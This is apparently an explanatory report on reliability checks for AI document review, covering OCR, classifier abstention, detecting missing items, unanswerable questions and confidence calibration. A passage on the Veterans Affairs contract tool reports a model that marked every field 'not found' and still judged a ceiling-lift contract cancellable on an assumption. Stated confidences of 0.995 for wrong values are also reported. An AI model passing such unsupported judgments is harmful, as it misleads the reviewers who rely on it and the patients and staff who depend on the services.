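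The upload page should also let people submit the document anyway after a try or two. Some originals are faint or torn, and someone applying for benefits with an old phone may be unable to take a better picture.

The tool can also clean the image. Straightening the page and increasing the contrast are fairly safe, because they work with strokes that are already there. Removing specks is riskier, because it can delete a decimal point and turn 1.5 into 15. No cleaning can restore rows of dots that a fax machine never sent. The tool should keep the original image so that anyone who doubts a value can check it.

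A second OCR program or model can reveal doubt that the first one did not report. Comparing only the fields that the review needs gives more useful warnings than comparing whole pages. When Larson and Leach compared Textract and Tesseract, the two programs shared 85% to 89% of their words on a typical letter, memo, email or resume, but only 9% on a typical handwritten page. A rule that flagged every page on which the programs disagreed would therefore flag nearly all the handwriting.

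Zhang's results also give some support to using second readers. He compared several ways of predicting which of the four grades the person had given a transcription. Asking GPT-4o to judge the transcription against the page scored 40.0 on F1, a measure from 0 to 100 that penalizes both missed cases and false alarms. Measuring how closely several models' transcriptions agreed scored 48.0, mainly because it was better at recognizing transcriptions with small mistakes. It was worse at recognizing excellent ones, scoring 57 to GPT-4o's 72. Zhang helped develop the agreement method, and all the grades come from one person, so the advantage needs confirmation.

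The last option is to send the page to a person. People cope far better than software with creases, shadows and odd handwriting. But if a fax reproduced a character in only five rows of dots, a clerk has no more detail to work from than the software does, and may do better to phone the testing laboratory than to study the page.

### Sharp images with the wrong digits

All of these checks assume that an unreliable image will look bad. In 2013 the German computer scientist David Kriesel found that some Xerox office machines were changing numbers in the documents they scanned. On one building plan, three rooms had areas of 14.13, 21.11 and 17.42 square meters. In the scan, all three were labeled 14.13, in sharp, neatly placed digits.

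The cause was a compression method that saves space by storing repeated shapes only once. The software cut the page into small patches, many containing a character or two. When two patches looked similar enough, it stored one and used it in both places. In small print, a 6 could look enough like an 8 that the software replaced it with a clear 8. Xerox later released an update that turned this kind of matching off.

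The image was good, so no measure of image quality could have caught the error. OCR would have read the false digits correctly and with high confidence, and both a second reader and a person would have agreed. An error like this can only be found by comparing the value with other information, such as another copy of the document, a total, or the room's dimensions on the same plan.

Software that uses AI to sharpen images can cause the same kind of error. Developers train it on pairs of damaged and clean images to produce the clean image that best fits the damaged one. When the remaining strokes could belong to a 45 or a 90, the software still has to draw something, and it may draw a crisp 90. The smudge is then gone from the image, so even a reading model trained to leave unreadable characters blank may transcribe the 90.

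Quality ratings offer little protection against characters that cleaning software has changed. Ma and colleagues' volunteers rated 5,000 images that had all been through such software, some of it based on AI. They scored overall quality, sharpness and color, but not whether the characters were still correct, so an enhanced image with a wrong digit could get top marks.

An office that wants to use such software can have its review tool read both the original and the enhanced image and compare the results. If the tool reads "?0" in the original and "90" in the enhanced version, the 9 came from the enhancement, and the tool should treat the rating as uncertain. Reviewers should also see the original image.

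### A new look or a new type

A sharp scan can still be of an unfamiliar document type. Most tools sort incoming documents with a classifier, a model that assigns each document a type from a fixed list. For submittals, the types might be data sheet, hardware list, certificate and test report.

A certificate from a laboratory the office has never dealt with is a known type with a new look. The classifier should still label it a certificate, although the tool may need help finding the rating on it. A warranty letter is a type outside the list, so any label the classifier gives it will be wrong. An ideal check would let the certificate through and stop the letter, but this is hard because both differ from the documents the classifier was trained on.

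The simplest check uses the classifier's own probabilities. The model first gives each type i a raw score z_i, then converts the scores into probabilities:

p_i = e^(z_i) / (e^(z_1) + e^(z_2) + … + e^(z_K))

The tool holds the document if the highest probability it assigns to any type on the list is below a threshold. The weakness of this method is that the probabilities always add up to 1, even when the document fits none of the types.

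Suppose a document's raw scores for certificate, data sheet and hardware list are 4, 1 and 0. The probability for certificate is 54.6 / (54.6 + 2.7 + 1), or 94%. A warranty letter might fit all three types poorly and get 1, −2 and −3. The gaps between the scores are the same, so the probability for certificate is again 94%.

An alternative called the energy score avoids this by keeping the overall size of the raw scores. In its simplest form it is the logarithm of the sum in the formula above:

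E = log(e^(z_1) + e^(z_2) + … + e^(z_K))

This gives 4.07 for the certificate and 1.07 for the letter, so a threshold of 2 or 3 would separate them.

A tool can also measure how far a new document is from the nearest one it has handled before. To do this, a model turns each document into a long list of numbers, with similar documents getting similar lists. The office might set the limit so that 95% of its ordinary documents fall within it. This method needs no examples of unfamiliar document types, but it measures only the kind of similarity the model has learned. A certificate with a new layout may be far from every known certificate, and a warranty letter on a familiar manufacturer's letterhead may be close to that manufacturer's data sheets.

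Finally, developers can add "none of these" to the list of types and train the classifier on examples of documents that belong there. This works best when a new document of an unlisted type resembles those examples. Warranty letters and delivery notes are easy to collect, but nobody can collect examples of everything people might send.

### What the RVL-CDIP tests found

RVL-CDIP, the tobacco collection on which Larson and Leach compared OCR programs, is also the standard test for document classifiers. Its pages fall into 16 types, such as letter, invoice and resume. Almost all the pages are scans of paper, and none is later than 2006. Classifiers reach well above 90% accuracy on it, but the test pages are much like those they were trained on.

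*Evaluating Out-of-Distribution Performance on Document Image Classifiers* (Larson, Lim and colleagues, 2022) introduced two further sets for testing classifiers. RVL-CDIP-N had 1,002 mostly recent documents that belonged to the 16 known types but came from other sources and looked different. RVL-CDIP-O had 3,415 documents of other types, such as court filings, sheet music and schedules.

Classifiers trained on the tobacco pages did much worse on the new-looking documents. The most accurate of the six, an image model called DiT, fell from 93% to 79%, and an older one, AlexNet, fell from 89% to 57%. Adding artificial scanner noise to the new documents made little difference for most models, so a lack of noise probably wasn't the main reason for the drop.

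The researchers then tested whether class probabilities and energy scores could separate documents of known types from outside documents. They measured this with AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen document of a known type scores higher than a randomly chosen outside document. An AUC of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than chance. The AUCs were between 0.84 and 0.92 when the known documents came from the tobacco collection, but fell to between 0.55 and 0.75 when they came from RVL-CDIP-N. The second test is closer to what an office faces, since its incoming documents will rarely look like the pages a developer used for training.

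In *GVdoc*, Mohbat, Zaki and colleagues (2023) reported a far better result on the same documents. Their classifier ignores the page's appearance and uses only the words and their positions. With the threshold set to accept 95% of RVL-CDIP-N, it also accepted 0.2% of outside documents when using the energy score, but 65% when using class probability. The model and documents were the same, so the choice of score can matter a great deal.

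Larson and Leach's October 2026 audit raises doubts about the collection behind all of these results. They reviewed all 400,000 pages and found that about 10.5% had wrong labels. About 35% of the test pages had a near-copy among the training pages. 92% of the pages carried an identification number from the lawsuits that made them public, and these numbers alone were enough to predict a page's type 69% of the time. A classifier in an office might similarly learn to rely on a fax header or a date stamp.

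The audit also found that some documents other researchers had treated as outside RVL-CDIP's categories actually belonged to them. One team used receipts, which belong to "budget", and another used business cards, which belong to "resume". The first team's test therefore counted a classifier as wrong when it correctly accepted a receipt as a budget document. The researchers could hardly have known, because the collection's creators never published definitions of the categories. RVL-CDIP-O does not have this problem. An office can avoid it by writing down what each of its document types includes before testing a tool.

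Larson and Leach repeated the abstention tests with 13 classifiers and 2,915 outside documents. The table gives the AUC of the energy score for five of the classifiers.

| Classifier | Input | Known types from the tobacco files | Known types from new sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | Image | 0.914 | 0.673 |
| ResNet-50 | Image | 0.875 | 0.600 |
| Donut | Image | 0.960 | 0.840 |
| RoBERTa | Text | 0.857 | 0.871 |
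| LayoutLMv3 | Text, positions and image | 0.907 | 0.838 |

The three image classifiers did worse when the documents of known types also looked new, but RoBERTa, which uses only the text, did not. Larson and Leach conclude that the image models had learned what the old scans looked like. The models' confidence fell for anything that looked modern, whether or not its type was known. A check that uses the text is therefore a better choice for an office that receives documents in many layouts.

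Even the text-based checks were weak. When the threshold was set to accept 95% of documents of known types from new sources, the best of the 13 models also accepted 59.5% of the outside documents. GVdoc was not among the models tested, so its much better result still lacks independent confirmation.

Training on corrected labels raised LayoutLMv3's accuracy on the new-looking documents from 84% to 97%, mostly because it learned to recognize modern handwritten pages. The AUCs for separating the new-looking documents from outside documents generally rose too. But average confidence on outside documents also rose in all nine models that Larson and Leach compared in this way. AlexNet's average top probability for outside documents rose from 82% to 84%. It still separated the two groups better because its average for the known types rose more, from 88% to 93%.

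Some models that had never been trained on the collection gave some of the better results. SigLIP 2, a general model that matches images with captions, scores a page against descriptions such as "a photo of a letter document". On the new-looking documents, it reached an AUC of 0.916 using class probability, higher than any of the 13 trained classifiers reached before the label correction. An office that lacks thousands of well-labeled examples may do better starting with a general model like this.

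### Why most flags are false alarms

Even a good detector raises many false alarms when unfamiliar documents are rare. Suppose 200 of 10,000 incoming documents are unfamiliar. A detector catches 95% of them and wrongly flags 10% of the rest:

unfamiliar documents flagged = 0.95 × 200 = 190

ordinary documents flagged = 0.10 × 9,800 = 980

share of flags that are right = 190 / (190 + 980) = 16%

About five of every six flags are therefore false alarms. In a demonstration with 100 unfamiliar and 100 ordinary documents, the same detector would raise 95 correct flags and 10 false ones, so about 90% of its flags would be right. A buyer who sees a figure like that should ask what share of the test documents were unfamiliar.

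The same calculation can use the published results if outside types are taken to represent all unfamiliar documents. Both tests set the threshold to accept 95% of documents of known types, so 5% of the 9,800 ordinary documents, or 490, would be false alarms.

| Detector | Unfamiliar documents caught, of 200 | False alarms | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example above | 190 | 980 | 16% |
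| Best model in Larson and Leach's test | 81 | 490 | 14% |
| GVdoc with the energy score, from Mohbat and colleagues | 200 | 490 | 29% |
| Example above, with 1% false alarms | 190 | 98 | 66% |

GVdoc would catch essentially every unfamiliar document, but most of its flags would still be false. Reducing false alarms from 10% to 1% raises the share of correct flags far more than catching the last few unfamiliar documents does.

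Whether 16% is acceptable depends on what staff do with flagged documents. If they retype every one, they retype 980 ordinary documents unnecessarily. If they only glance at the first page to confirm the type, at perhaps 20 seconds each, checking all 1,170 flagged documents takes six and a half hours. The 980 ordinary documents then go back to the tool, which extracts their values as usual.

Grouping similar documents can shorten the work further, because unfamiliar documents often arrive in batches. If a new supplier sends 50 invoices with the same layout, a clerk can confirm the type once for all of them. Developers can also use the clerk's answers as real examples for the "none of these" class, which helps as the mix of incoming documents gradually changes.

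## Finding missing pages, attachments and answers

Checks on image quality and document type work only on pages that arrived, so they cannot detect that the air-leakage report is missing from the fire-door submittal. A clerk would notice its absence by comparing the package with a list of what should be there. Language models are surprisingly bad at finding what is missing when they are given the whole package without such a list.

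### Why language models overlook gaps

*AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 language models on what should be an easy version of the task. Each model received an original document and a copy with about 10% of the lines removed, and had to list the missing lines. The 4,302 test items used poems, number sequences, and code changes from GitHub, a site where programmers share software.

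The score is F1, which combines two rates. Precision is the share of the lines the model listed that really were missing, and recall is the share of the missing lines that it listed:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If 10 lines are missing and a model lists 12 lines, 8 of them correctly, its precision is 67%, its recall is 80% and its F1 is 73%. Copying out the whole original would give perfect recall but very low precision. These are some of the results:

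| Model | Average | Code changes | Poems | Number sequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, reasoning | 71.2 | 30.9 | 87.3 | 95.4 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, reasoning | 69.6 | 40.0 | 72.7 | 96.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 66.9 | 35.7 | 73.5 | 91.4 |
| GPT-4.1 | 49.3 | 36.2 | 54.3 | 57.5 |
| GPT-4o | 42.0 | 39.4 | 38.4 | 48.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1, reasoning | 30.4 | 23.1 | 38.7 | 29.5 |

No model scored above 40 on code changes. Fu and colleagues point out that a simple program comparing the two versions could solve every item.

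The researchers suspect that the cause is attention, the weight a model gives each part of its input. A deleted line leaves nothing in the copy for the model to weigh. To test this, they put the words "missing line" wherever they had removed something. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's average score rose from 66.9 to 83.3, and the average for Llama 4 Maverick, an open model, rose from 40.2 to 62.1. This fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, because the markers also show where the gaps are, which would help any reader.

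In another comparison, Fu and colleagues inserted lines from a Harry Potter dataset instead of deleting lines. Three models scored about 99% on poems and at least 86% on code changes. Lines about Harry Potter stand out in code, though, so their oddness may explain part of the difference.

The models also did worse when fewer lines were missing. That is discouraging for document review, where a package often lacks just one item out of many.

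These models date from early 2025 or before, but a more realistic test from August 2026 found a similar weakness. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) studied AI scribes, which draft a doctor's notes from a conversation with a patient. A second model, called a judge, often checks the draft against the transcript. The researchers made pairs of notes that differed by one error and counted how often the judge gave the flawed note the lower score, where guessing would give 50%. Across eight judge designs, the flawed note got the lower score 79% to 94% of the time when it had an added or altered fact, but only 50% to 63% of the time when a fact was missing.

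Rewording the question, taking votes and automatically optimizing the prompt changed how many notes the judges flagged, but did not make them usefully better at telling complete notes from incomplete ones. Physicians do not seem to have the same trouble with omissions. Fox and colleagues cite an earlier study in which physicians caught omissions about as often as factual errors.

Detection improved when the model first listed the facts in the transcript and then checked, one by one, whether the note contained each of them. The list accounted for about a third of the improvement and the separate checks for the rest. A version that ran these steps separately caught 24.6% of the notes with omissions and raised false alarms on 2.7% of complete notes. Another version did everything in a single request and raised false alarms on 6.2% of complete notes. It caught 36.9% of the notes with omissions,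 which means it still missed almost two-thirds of them.

Both versions failed when the note repeated the removed fact somewhere else. A submittal poses a similar problem because its cover sheet mentions the air-leakage report. A model asked whether the package includes that report may find the mention and answer yes, even if the report is missing.

Document review has one advantage over this experiment, because the rules of a benefit program or a building specification usually set out in advance what people must submit. A scribe's judge has to work out from a conversation which facts matter.

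### Questions that a document cannot answer

A model can also fail by answering a question when the information is not in the document. MMLongBench-Doc, which tests models on long PDFs, deliberately includes such questions. *MMLongBench-Doc-V2* (Mingtian Zhang, 2026) presents a corrected version with 1,071 questions, 208 of which (19%) have no answer in the document. A model gets credit for these only if it clearly declines to answer. If it declines but then offers the nearest figure it could find, that counts as an answer.

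In *InSight-doc*, Li, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained a small open model, Qwen3-VL-8B, to start from a coarse image of each page and zoom in where it needed more detail. About a fifth of the worked examples in its training had no answer in the document, as did 45% of the questions in a later stage that rewarded correct responses. They report F1 scores for recognizing unanswerable questions in the original MMLongBench-Doc and a similar test, DUDE, with pages at 50 and 100 dots per inch.

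| Model | DUDE, 50 | DUDE, 100 | MMLongBench-Doc, 50 | MMLongBench-Doc, 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 44.5 | 57.4 | 48.5 | 55.9 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B with zoom | 50.7 | 55.6 | 58.7 | 62.7 |
| InSight-doc-8B | 69.1 | 72.4 | 74.4 | 75.1 |

A model that declined every question would have perfect recall and a precision of about 20% on MMLongBench-Doc, for an F1 of roughly 34. The untrained model scored 48.5, not far above that. Its score rises with resolution, which suggests that models are worse at detecting that something is absent when the page image is less clear. The zoom tool alone helped less than the training did. All three rows use the same small base model, and larger models may do better.

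Buyers who see a score on one of these tests should ask whether it covers the unanswerable questions. *TAEC* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), for example, evaluates its system on only the 847 MMLongBench-Doc questions that have answers. That is reasonable for a study of how well a system uses evidence, but the accuracy score doesn't measure whether the system abstains when it should.

### "None" is sometimes an answer

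Zhang found that the original test treated similar questions inconsistently. One question about a brochure was how many dogs and cats appeared on a page, and the correct answer was zero. Another was how many people on a different page wore sunglasses, and the correct answer was "not answerable". A model could understand the brochure and still lose points on either question.

Under Zhang's rule, "none" is a correct answer when the place the question names exists and the thing asked about is verifiably absent from it. For example, "none" correctly answers a question about how many bicycles appear in a street photograph that shows three cars, a truck and no bicycles. If the place itself is missing, as when a question asks about "Figure 10" in a paper without a Figure 10, the question has no answer. "None" would claim too much, because nobody can say what the figure would have contained.

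When an applicant writes "none" on a complete page headed "Other income", the tool can read that as an answer, but if the page is missing, it has no information about the applicant's other income. An empty box is ambiguous, because the applicant may have had nothing to declare or may have skipped the question. A form can prevent this ambiguity by including a "none" box to tick.

Zhang warns against deciding by eye that a document has no matching items. The answer to one question stayed "none" through two rounds of review, until a short program counted the matching items and found one. Human reviewers make this kind of mistake too, and Zhang corrected 14 questions that people had marked unanswerable although the document contained an answer.

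### Making the list of required items

A more dependable procedure uses the language model last. The office first lists the items required by the rules or the specification. Ordinary code then matches the documents to the list and checks page numbers and references. Finally, the model answers questions about what particular pages contain.

Seelam and colleagues automated the first step for construction specifications, which can run to more than 1,000 pages. Most specifications follow a standard numbering system called MasterFormat, and fixed rules use these numbers to split the text into sections before the language model extracts anything. On 20 real specifications, the tool had an F1 score of 94.3% and took 94% less time than manual work. A contractor had used it for six months when the paper appeared.

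Two lists of required items can have the same F1 but differ greatly in how many items they omit. Suppose a specification requires 200 items. A list with 99% precision and 90% recall has an F1 of 94.3% and omits 20 of them. If the two rates are reversed, F1 is the same, but the list omits only 2 items and includes about 22 unnecessary ones. The second list is much better for finding missing documents, because a reviewer can delete an unnecessary item on seeing it, but the tool will never report a document missing if the list omits it. A person should therefore check the list against the specification before the office uses it. They need to do this only once for each project or benefit program.

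Requirements also turn up in unexpected places. Procore's *Submittal Builder with AI*, the documentation for a commercial tool, mentions requirements outside the "Submittals" parts of a specification, for instance under "Warranty". *Large Language Models for Assisting American College Applications* (Liu, You and colleagues, 2026) describes policies scattered over several web pages and long FAQs.

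Some items are required only under certain conditions. In an example from Liu and colleagues, a form asks for a visa type only if the student is not a US citizen. For the fire door, the office would record that the leakage report is required if the door must hold back smoke. When the tool cannot read the answer that decides whether an item is required, it should keep the item on the list and note the uncertainty, because dropping the item would assume that the answer was no.

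The list should include individual values, because a document can arrive without information the review needs. In the European Union, manufacturers of many construction products must issue a declaration of performance, which often gives a fire protection class. *AgenticIE* (2025) notes that the regulation specifies what a declaration must contain but leaves the format open, so declarations may be scans or digital files in various languages. An office can use the regulation to list the required values, but it can't predict where they will appear on the page.

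A sender's cover sheet is useful but can't replace this list. If the contractor forgot that the specification requires a warranty letter, the letter will be missing from both the package and the cover sheet, so a tool that compares only those two won't detect the omission.

### Matching documents and counting pages

Once the list exists, the tool tries to match each document to an item on it. If an item has no match, its document may be missing, or the tool may have misfiled it. Before reporting that a certificate is missing, the tool should check the documents it has not matched to anything.

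Page numbers allow the same kind of check within a document. If the footers say "page 1 of 5", "page 2 of 5", "page 4 of 5" and "page 5 of 5", then

missing pages = {1, 2, 3, 4, 5} − {1, 2, 4, 5} = {3}

The tool relies on OCR to read the footers, and a misread total could make it report a missing page that never existed. Since the total appears on every page, the tool can use the most common reading. Fax machines often print their own page number at the top of each sheet, and the tool has to keep these separate from the document's own numbers.

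References can also reveal missing pages. A program can search for phrases such as "see Appendix B" or "attached schedule" and check that the package has a matching heading. This might matter even when a certificate is legible and looks complete. For example, if a certificate's 90-minute rating applies to the door models listed in Appendix B, and Appendix B is missing, the certificate doesn't establish that a particular door has that rating.

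Once these checks are complete, a language model is useful if it gets narrow questions about whether something is on the page, such as "Does this page give an air-leakage rate, and on which line?" Code can then check that the line the model quotes appears in a separate OCR reading of the page. This catches some invented text, though a damaged line may fail the check even when the model has read it correctly.

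### Checking 80,000 applications in Portugal

*Leveraging LLMs to Streamline the Review of Public Funding Applications* (Marques, Duarte and colleagues, 2025) describes a checklist tool for a Portuguese program that reimbursed people for energy-saving home improvements. The program received about 80,000 applications, with an average of eleven documents each, and reviewers had to complete a checklist of more than 80 items for every application. Some applicants left out essential documents or uploaded them in the wrong category, and others entered details that did not match their invoices.

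The tool used GPT-4o to extract values such as the buyer's name and the invoice amount, then compared them with the applicant's entries. It marked matching items "No Verification Needed" and flagged mismatches for a manual check. Reviewers' productivity rose by about 20%.

In a test on 200 applications with about 7,000 checks, 88% of the tool's results were correct. Most of the errors were minor, such as misspellings and false alerts. The researchers also report that reviewers could skip manual validation for an average of 76% of checks. This is hard to reconcile with the 88%, because by the researchers' definition every correct check could skip manual validation. The 76% may be an average across checklist sections with different numbers of items.

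About 10% of the documents were in file formats that the tool could not process. It left them out and showed the reviewer a notice that the application contained a document to check by hand. Without that notice, reviewers might have concluded that the applicant had never sent the information in those files.

The tool handled missing values less carefully. In one published prompt, the researchers told the model to return "None" for any value missing from a document, but gave it no separate response for a value it could not read. An invented sample report lists the inverter power on a solar installation's invoice as "None kW" and includes a request for the reviewer to confirm it. The reviewer can't tell whether the invoice omits the figure or the scan is too blurry to read. Marques and colleagues say that blurry scans reduced the tool's performance.

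### Four states for each required item

A tool can avoid this confusion by giving every item on the list one of four states.

| State | When the tool may use it | Who can settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Found and read | It located the item and read the value, which may be "none" | Usually nobody needs to |
| Found but unreadable | It located the item but could not make out the value | A person with better eyes than the software, or a sender with a better copy |
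| Not found | It read everything that could contain the item, and the item was not there | The sender |
| Not examined | Something that could contain the item went unread | The office, which already has the file |

"Not found" is the state tools are most likely to misuse, because it is a claim about the whole submission. A single unopened file or unidentifiable page can make that claim unsafe. If one page of a fax is completely black, it might be the missing leakage report, so the tool should keep the report marked "not examined" until someone identifies the page.

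These states describe only whether the tool found and read an item. A value marked "found and read" can still be wrong, so it goes on to the next check, which scores how likely it is to be correct.

"Not examined" also covers text that the tool itself cut off. Language models accept a limited amount of text, and developers sometimes set lower limits to save money. These limits still affect research in 2026. Li and colleagues gave each model at most 40 pages in their main comparison because some commercial services would not accept more. The documents in two of their four tests average 49 and 86 pages, so a model would not have received an answer on page 60.

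### The Veterans Affairs contract tool

In June 2025 ProPublica reported on a tool that treated "not examined" as "not found". Sahil Lavingia, a software engineer at the Department of Government Efficiency, had built it to help the US Department of Veterans Affairs decide which contracts to cancel. The department said it was reviewing all 76,000 of its contracts. The tool flagged more than 2,000 as "munchable", Lavingia's word for contracts the department could cancel.

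The tool gave its language model only the first 10,000 characters of each contract, or about 2,500 words. According to a comment in the code, this was "to stay within token limits". The comment is visible in *DOGE Developed Error-Prone AI Tool to “Munch” Veterans Affairs Contracts*, the Orlando Advocate's reprint of ProPublica's work. Tokens are the short pieces of text used to measure a model's input. Lavingia instructed the model to write "Not found" for any information it could not find. The model had no way to report that the information might be on a later page.

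The model then used the same opening pages to decide whether the contract was munchable. In a separate article on the instructions, ProPublica describes a contract for which the model marked every field "not found". The model still judged it munchable, on the grounds that it had no evidence of direct clinical support and was "assuming the contract is for administrative or related support services". The contract was for maintaining ceiling lifts, which hospital staff use to move patients safely.

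Lavingia acknowledged his code had flaws and said he had to use an older model that the department already had under contract. He also said nobody canceled a contract without human review, and the department described several rounds of review by its staff. ProPublica found that the department had canceled at least two dozen of the contracts on the list, but that does not show that the tool's mistakes caused the cancellations.

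A few lines of code could have prevented the confusion, because the tool has both the length of each contract and the amount of text the model received. For a contract of 100,000 characters, the model received 10%, so the tool should have marked every field the model could not find as "not examined". Since every field would then have been marked this way, the tool should have abstained from judging the contract.

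Splitting the contract into parts and reading them all would be better still, but the tool then has to combine the results correctly. A field is "not found" only if the tool read every part and none contained it. If the tool finds nothing in nine parts and a network error stops it from reading the tenth, the field is still "not examined".

### The four states applied to the fire door

These are the states of the ten values that the fire-door review needs.

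| Required values | State | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer, model, width, height, core material | Found and read | Data sheet |
| Closer, latch | Found and read | Hardware list |
| Testing laboratory | Found and read | Letterhead of the certificate |
| Fire rating | Found but unreadable | The strokes on the certificate fit 45 or 90 minutes |
| Air-leakage rate | Not found | The tool checked every page, and none is or could be the leakage report |

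If the contractor instead combined everything into one 60-page PDF, with the leakage report on page 52, and the tool stopped at page 40, the tool would mark the leakage rate "not examined". A tool without that state would call the report missing, and the architect would ask the contractor for a document already in the file. The contractor might well resend the same PDF, and the tool would stop at page 40 again.

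## Scoring how far each extracted value can be trusted

After a tool extracts a value, it needs to estimate how likely that value is to be correct. A good confidence score ranks correct values above wrong ones. It is also calibrated, so that about 90% of the values scored 0.90 are correct. A score can rank values well without being calibrated, and it can be calibrated without ranking them well.

### Ranking and calibration

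Suppose a tool reads 100 fields and a clerk checks them all. In this invented example, the tool gives only three different scores.

| Score | Values | Correct | Share correct | Gap between score and share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 50 | 49 | 98% | 0.01 |
| 0.95 | 30 | 21 | 70% | 0.25 |
| 0.90 | 20 | 4 | 20% | 0.70 |

Researchers measure ranking with AUROC, the same measure as the AUC in the tests of document classifiers. Here it is the chance that a randomly chosen correct value scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. The 74 correct and 26 wrong values form 1,924 pairs. The correct value has the higher score in 1,561 of them, and 302 are ties:

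AUROC = (1,561 + 302/2) / 1,924 = 0.89

To measure calibration, researchers group values with similar scores into bins and compare each bin's average score with its share of correct values. scikit-learn's *Probability calibration*, part of the guide to a widely used software library, describes this method. The expected calibration error is the average gap, weighted by the number of values n in each bin b out of N in total:

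calibration error = Σ (n_b / N) × |average score in b − share correct in b|

For the table this is 0.5 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.25 + 0.2 × 0.70 = 0.22, which is poor. The score ranks the values well, but an office that took 0.90 to mean "90% likely to be correct" would accept all 100 values, 26 of which are wrong.

Suppose the tool gives every value a score of 0.74, and 74% of the values are correct. The calibration error is zero, but the AUROC is 0.5, so the score can't help anyone choose which values to check.

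A score can have an excellent AUROC and calibration error but still be of little practical use. In *VERDICT*, Harikrishnan P M, Vignesh and colleagues (2026) scored whether a model had found the right place on the page for each value. In one test, the model had found the right place for only 1.9% of fields. Scoring nearly everything low gave an AUROC of 0.980 and a calibration error of 0.006, but the system could accept only about 1% of the fields.

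### Recalibrating a score

Poor calibration is easier to fix than poor ranking. In the first example, the office could replace scores of 0.99 with 0.98, 0.95 with 0.70 and 0.90 with 0.20. On those 100 fields, the calibration error would fall to zero, and the AUROC would stay at 0.89 because the fields would still be ranked in the same order.

Real scores take many different values, so software has to calculate the replacements. A common method, isotonic regression, sorts checked values from lowest score to highest and marks each one 1 if correct and 0 if wrong. Wherever a higher score has a worse result than the one below it, the method merges the two and gives both their average. If the results in order are 0, 1, 0, 1, 1, it merges the second and third, and the new scores are 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1, 1. Merging creates ties, so the AUROC can change slightly.

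The example also shows the danger of checking too few values. With only five checked, the method gives the top two a 100% chance of being correct. scikit-learn's *Calibration of predicted probabilities* advises against isotonic calibration with far fewer than 1,000 samples, because it tends to fit noise in the data.

Temperature scaling is a simpler method that divides a model's raw scores by a single number before turning them into probabilities. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) reported that it was often the most effective way to correct the poor calibration of neural networks at the time.

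Rescaling a confidence score cannot add information that the score lacks. In *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So*, Ferdous (2026) applied temperature scaling to a model that identified food in photographs. A temperature chosen on clear photographs reduced the calibration error on clear photographs from 0.090 to 0.002. On very dark photographs, the error rose from 0.650 to 0.756 because the model's original confidence had hardly responded to the darkness.

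### Signals from the model

A language model calculates a probability for each token it writes. Averaging these probabilities over a value gives a score at almost no extra cost. But a single wrong digit makes a whole number wrong, and an average can hide it. Suppose a certificate number takes eight tokens, seven with a probability of 0.99 and one with 0.40. Their geometric mean, a common choice of average, is

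(0.99^7 × 0.40)^(1/8) = 0.88

The lowest probability, 0.40, is a better warning.

A more serious problem is that a token's probability measures how likely the model is to write that token next given its input, not whether the input is right. If an OCR program has misread a 3 as an 8 and the model works from the OCR text, the model copies the 8 with a probability near 1, because nothing in the text suggests a 3. The same can happen with an image when a fax machine has closed the gaps in a 3. Kumar (2026) argues in *Beyond Logprobs* that token probabilities fail on documents because the error is often in the input, which the model has no way to check.

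In some models, token probabilities barely vary. *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that the average stayed at about 0.999 when Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered questions about images. Ferdous had better results with Qwen2-VL-2B, a smaller model from the same family. On 100 food photographs with strong glare, the model chose the right label out of four for 87, and token probability had an AUROC of 0.91. On very dark photographs, accuracy fell to 22% and the AUROC to 0.62, so token probability did little to separate right answers from wrong ones when most answers were wrong.

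Token probabilities are also becoming harder to get. *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that Claude models have never supplied them, Gemini models stopped doing so with version 3.0 Pro, and GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 supply them only in some configurations. An office that relies on these probabilities could lose them by upgrading its model.

Any model can output its confidence as text, for instance as a number from 0 to 100, but the number is often high whether or not the value is correct. Qwen2-VL-2B's average stated confidence stayed between 0.87 and 0.90 under every condition that Ferdous tested, including the very dark photographs. *Perception, Layout, and Validation* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a study from the Singapore bank OCBC, describes a similar failure on a legible page. A broadcast confirmation was issued on July 21, 2020, but Gemini 3.1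 Flash-Lite gave the issue date as August 6, the print date in the footer, with a stated confidence of 0.995.

Hsiao presents evidence that newer models are better calibrated when the prompt warns them that they have been overconfident and asks them to argue both sides before answering. When ten models judged whether texts were faithful to their sources, this prompt lowered the calibration error of all ten. Claude Sonnet 4.5's error fell from 9.1% to 3.3%. Most of the improvement came from the warning. The models judged text and did not read page images, so the prompt still needs testing on documents.

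The tool can also have the model read the page several times, with some randomness, and count how often it gives the same value. If the model gives the smudged fire rating a 60% chance of being 90 minutes and a 40% chance of being 45 minutes, five samples all agree only 0.6^5 + 0.4^5, or 9%, of the time, and the disagreement is a useful warning. But if the model gives 90 minutes a 98% chance, all five samples agree about 90% of the time, even if the true rating is 45 minutes.

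Jin and colleagues found that many extraction errors are of this second kind, where the model returns the same wrong value every time. Repeated sampling also produces coarse scores. Kumar points out that five samples allow only six, from none in agreement to all five.

A model's internal states, the numbers it computes while reading, can also carry information about errors, but commercial services do not usually expose them.

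### Signals from a second reading

Reading a document again with another model, or with the same model given a different task, can catch errors that repeating the same reading misses. For example, comparing models' transcriptions of the Uruguayan microfilm would have exposed the words they invented for an unreadable patch. Fire ratings are harder to check this way because only a few are common, so two models may well make the same guess. A second reading would not have caught the Xerox errors.

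A second model can check the first one's output instead of reading the page afresh. *Real-Time Trustworthiness Scoring for LLM Structured Outputs and Data Extraction* (Goh and Mueller, 2026) describes such a system, built at the software company Cleanlab. It calls a checking model five times with different instructions. In some calls the model scores each field, and in others it flags the fields that look wrong. The system counts a flagged field as 0.1 and any other as 0.9, then averages the results from all five calls.

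In tests, this method ranked field errors better than asking the checker to score every field in one call or making a separate call for each field, which costs more as forms get longer. The test documents were text, so the checker did not have to read poor images.

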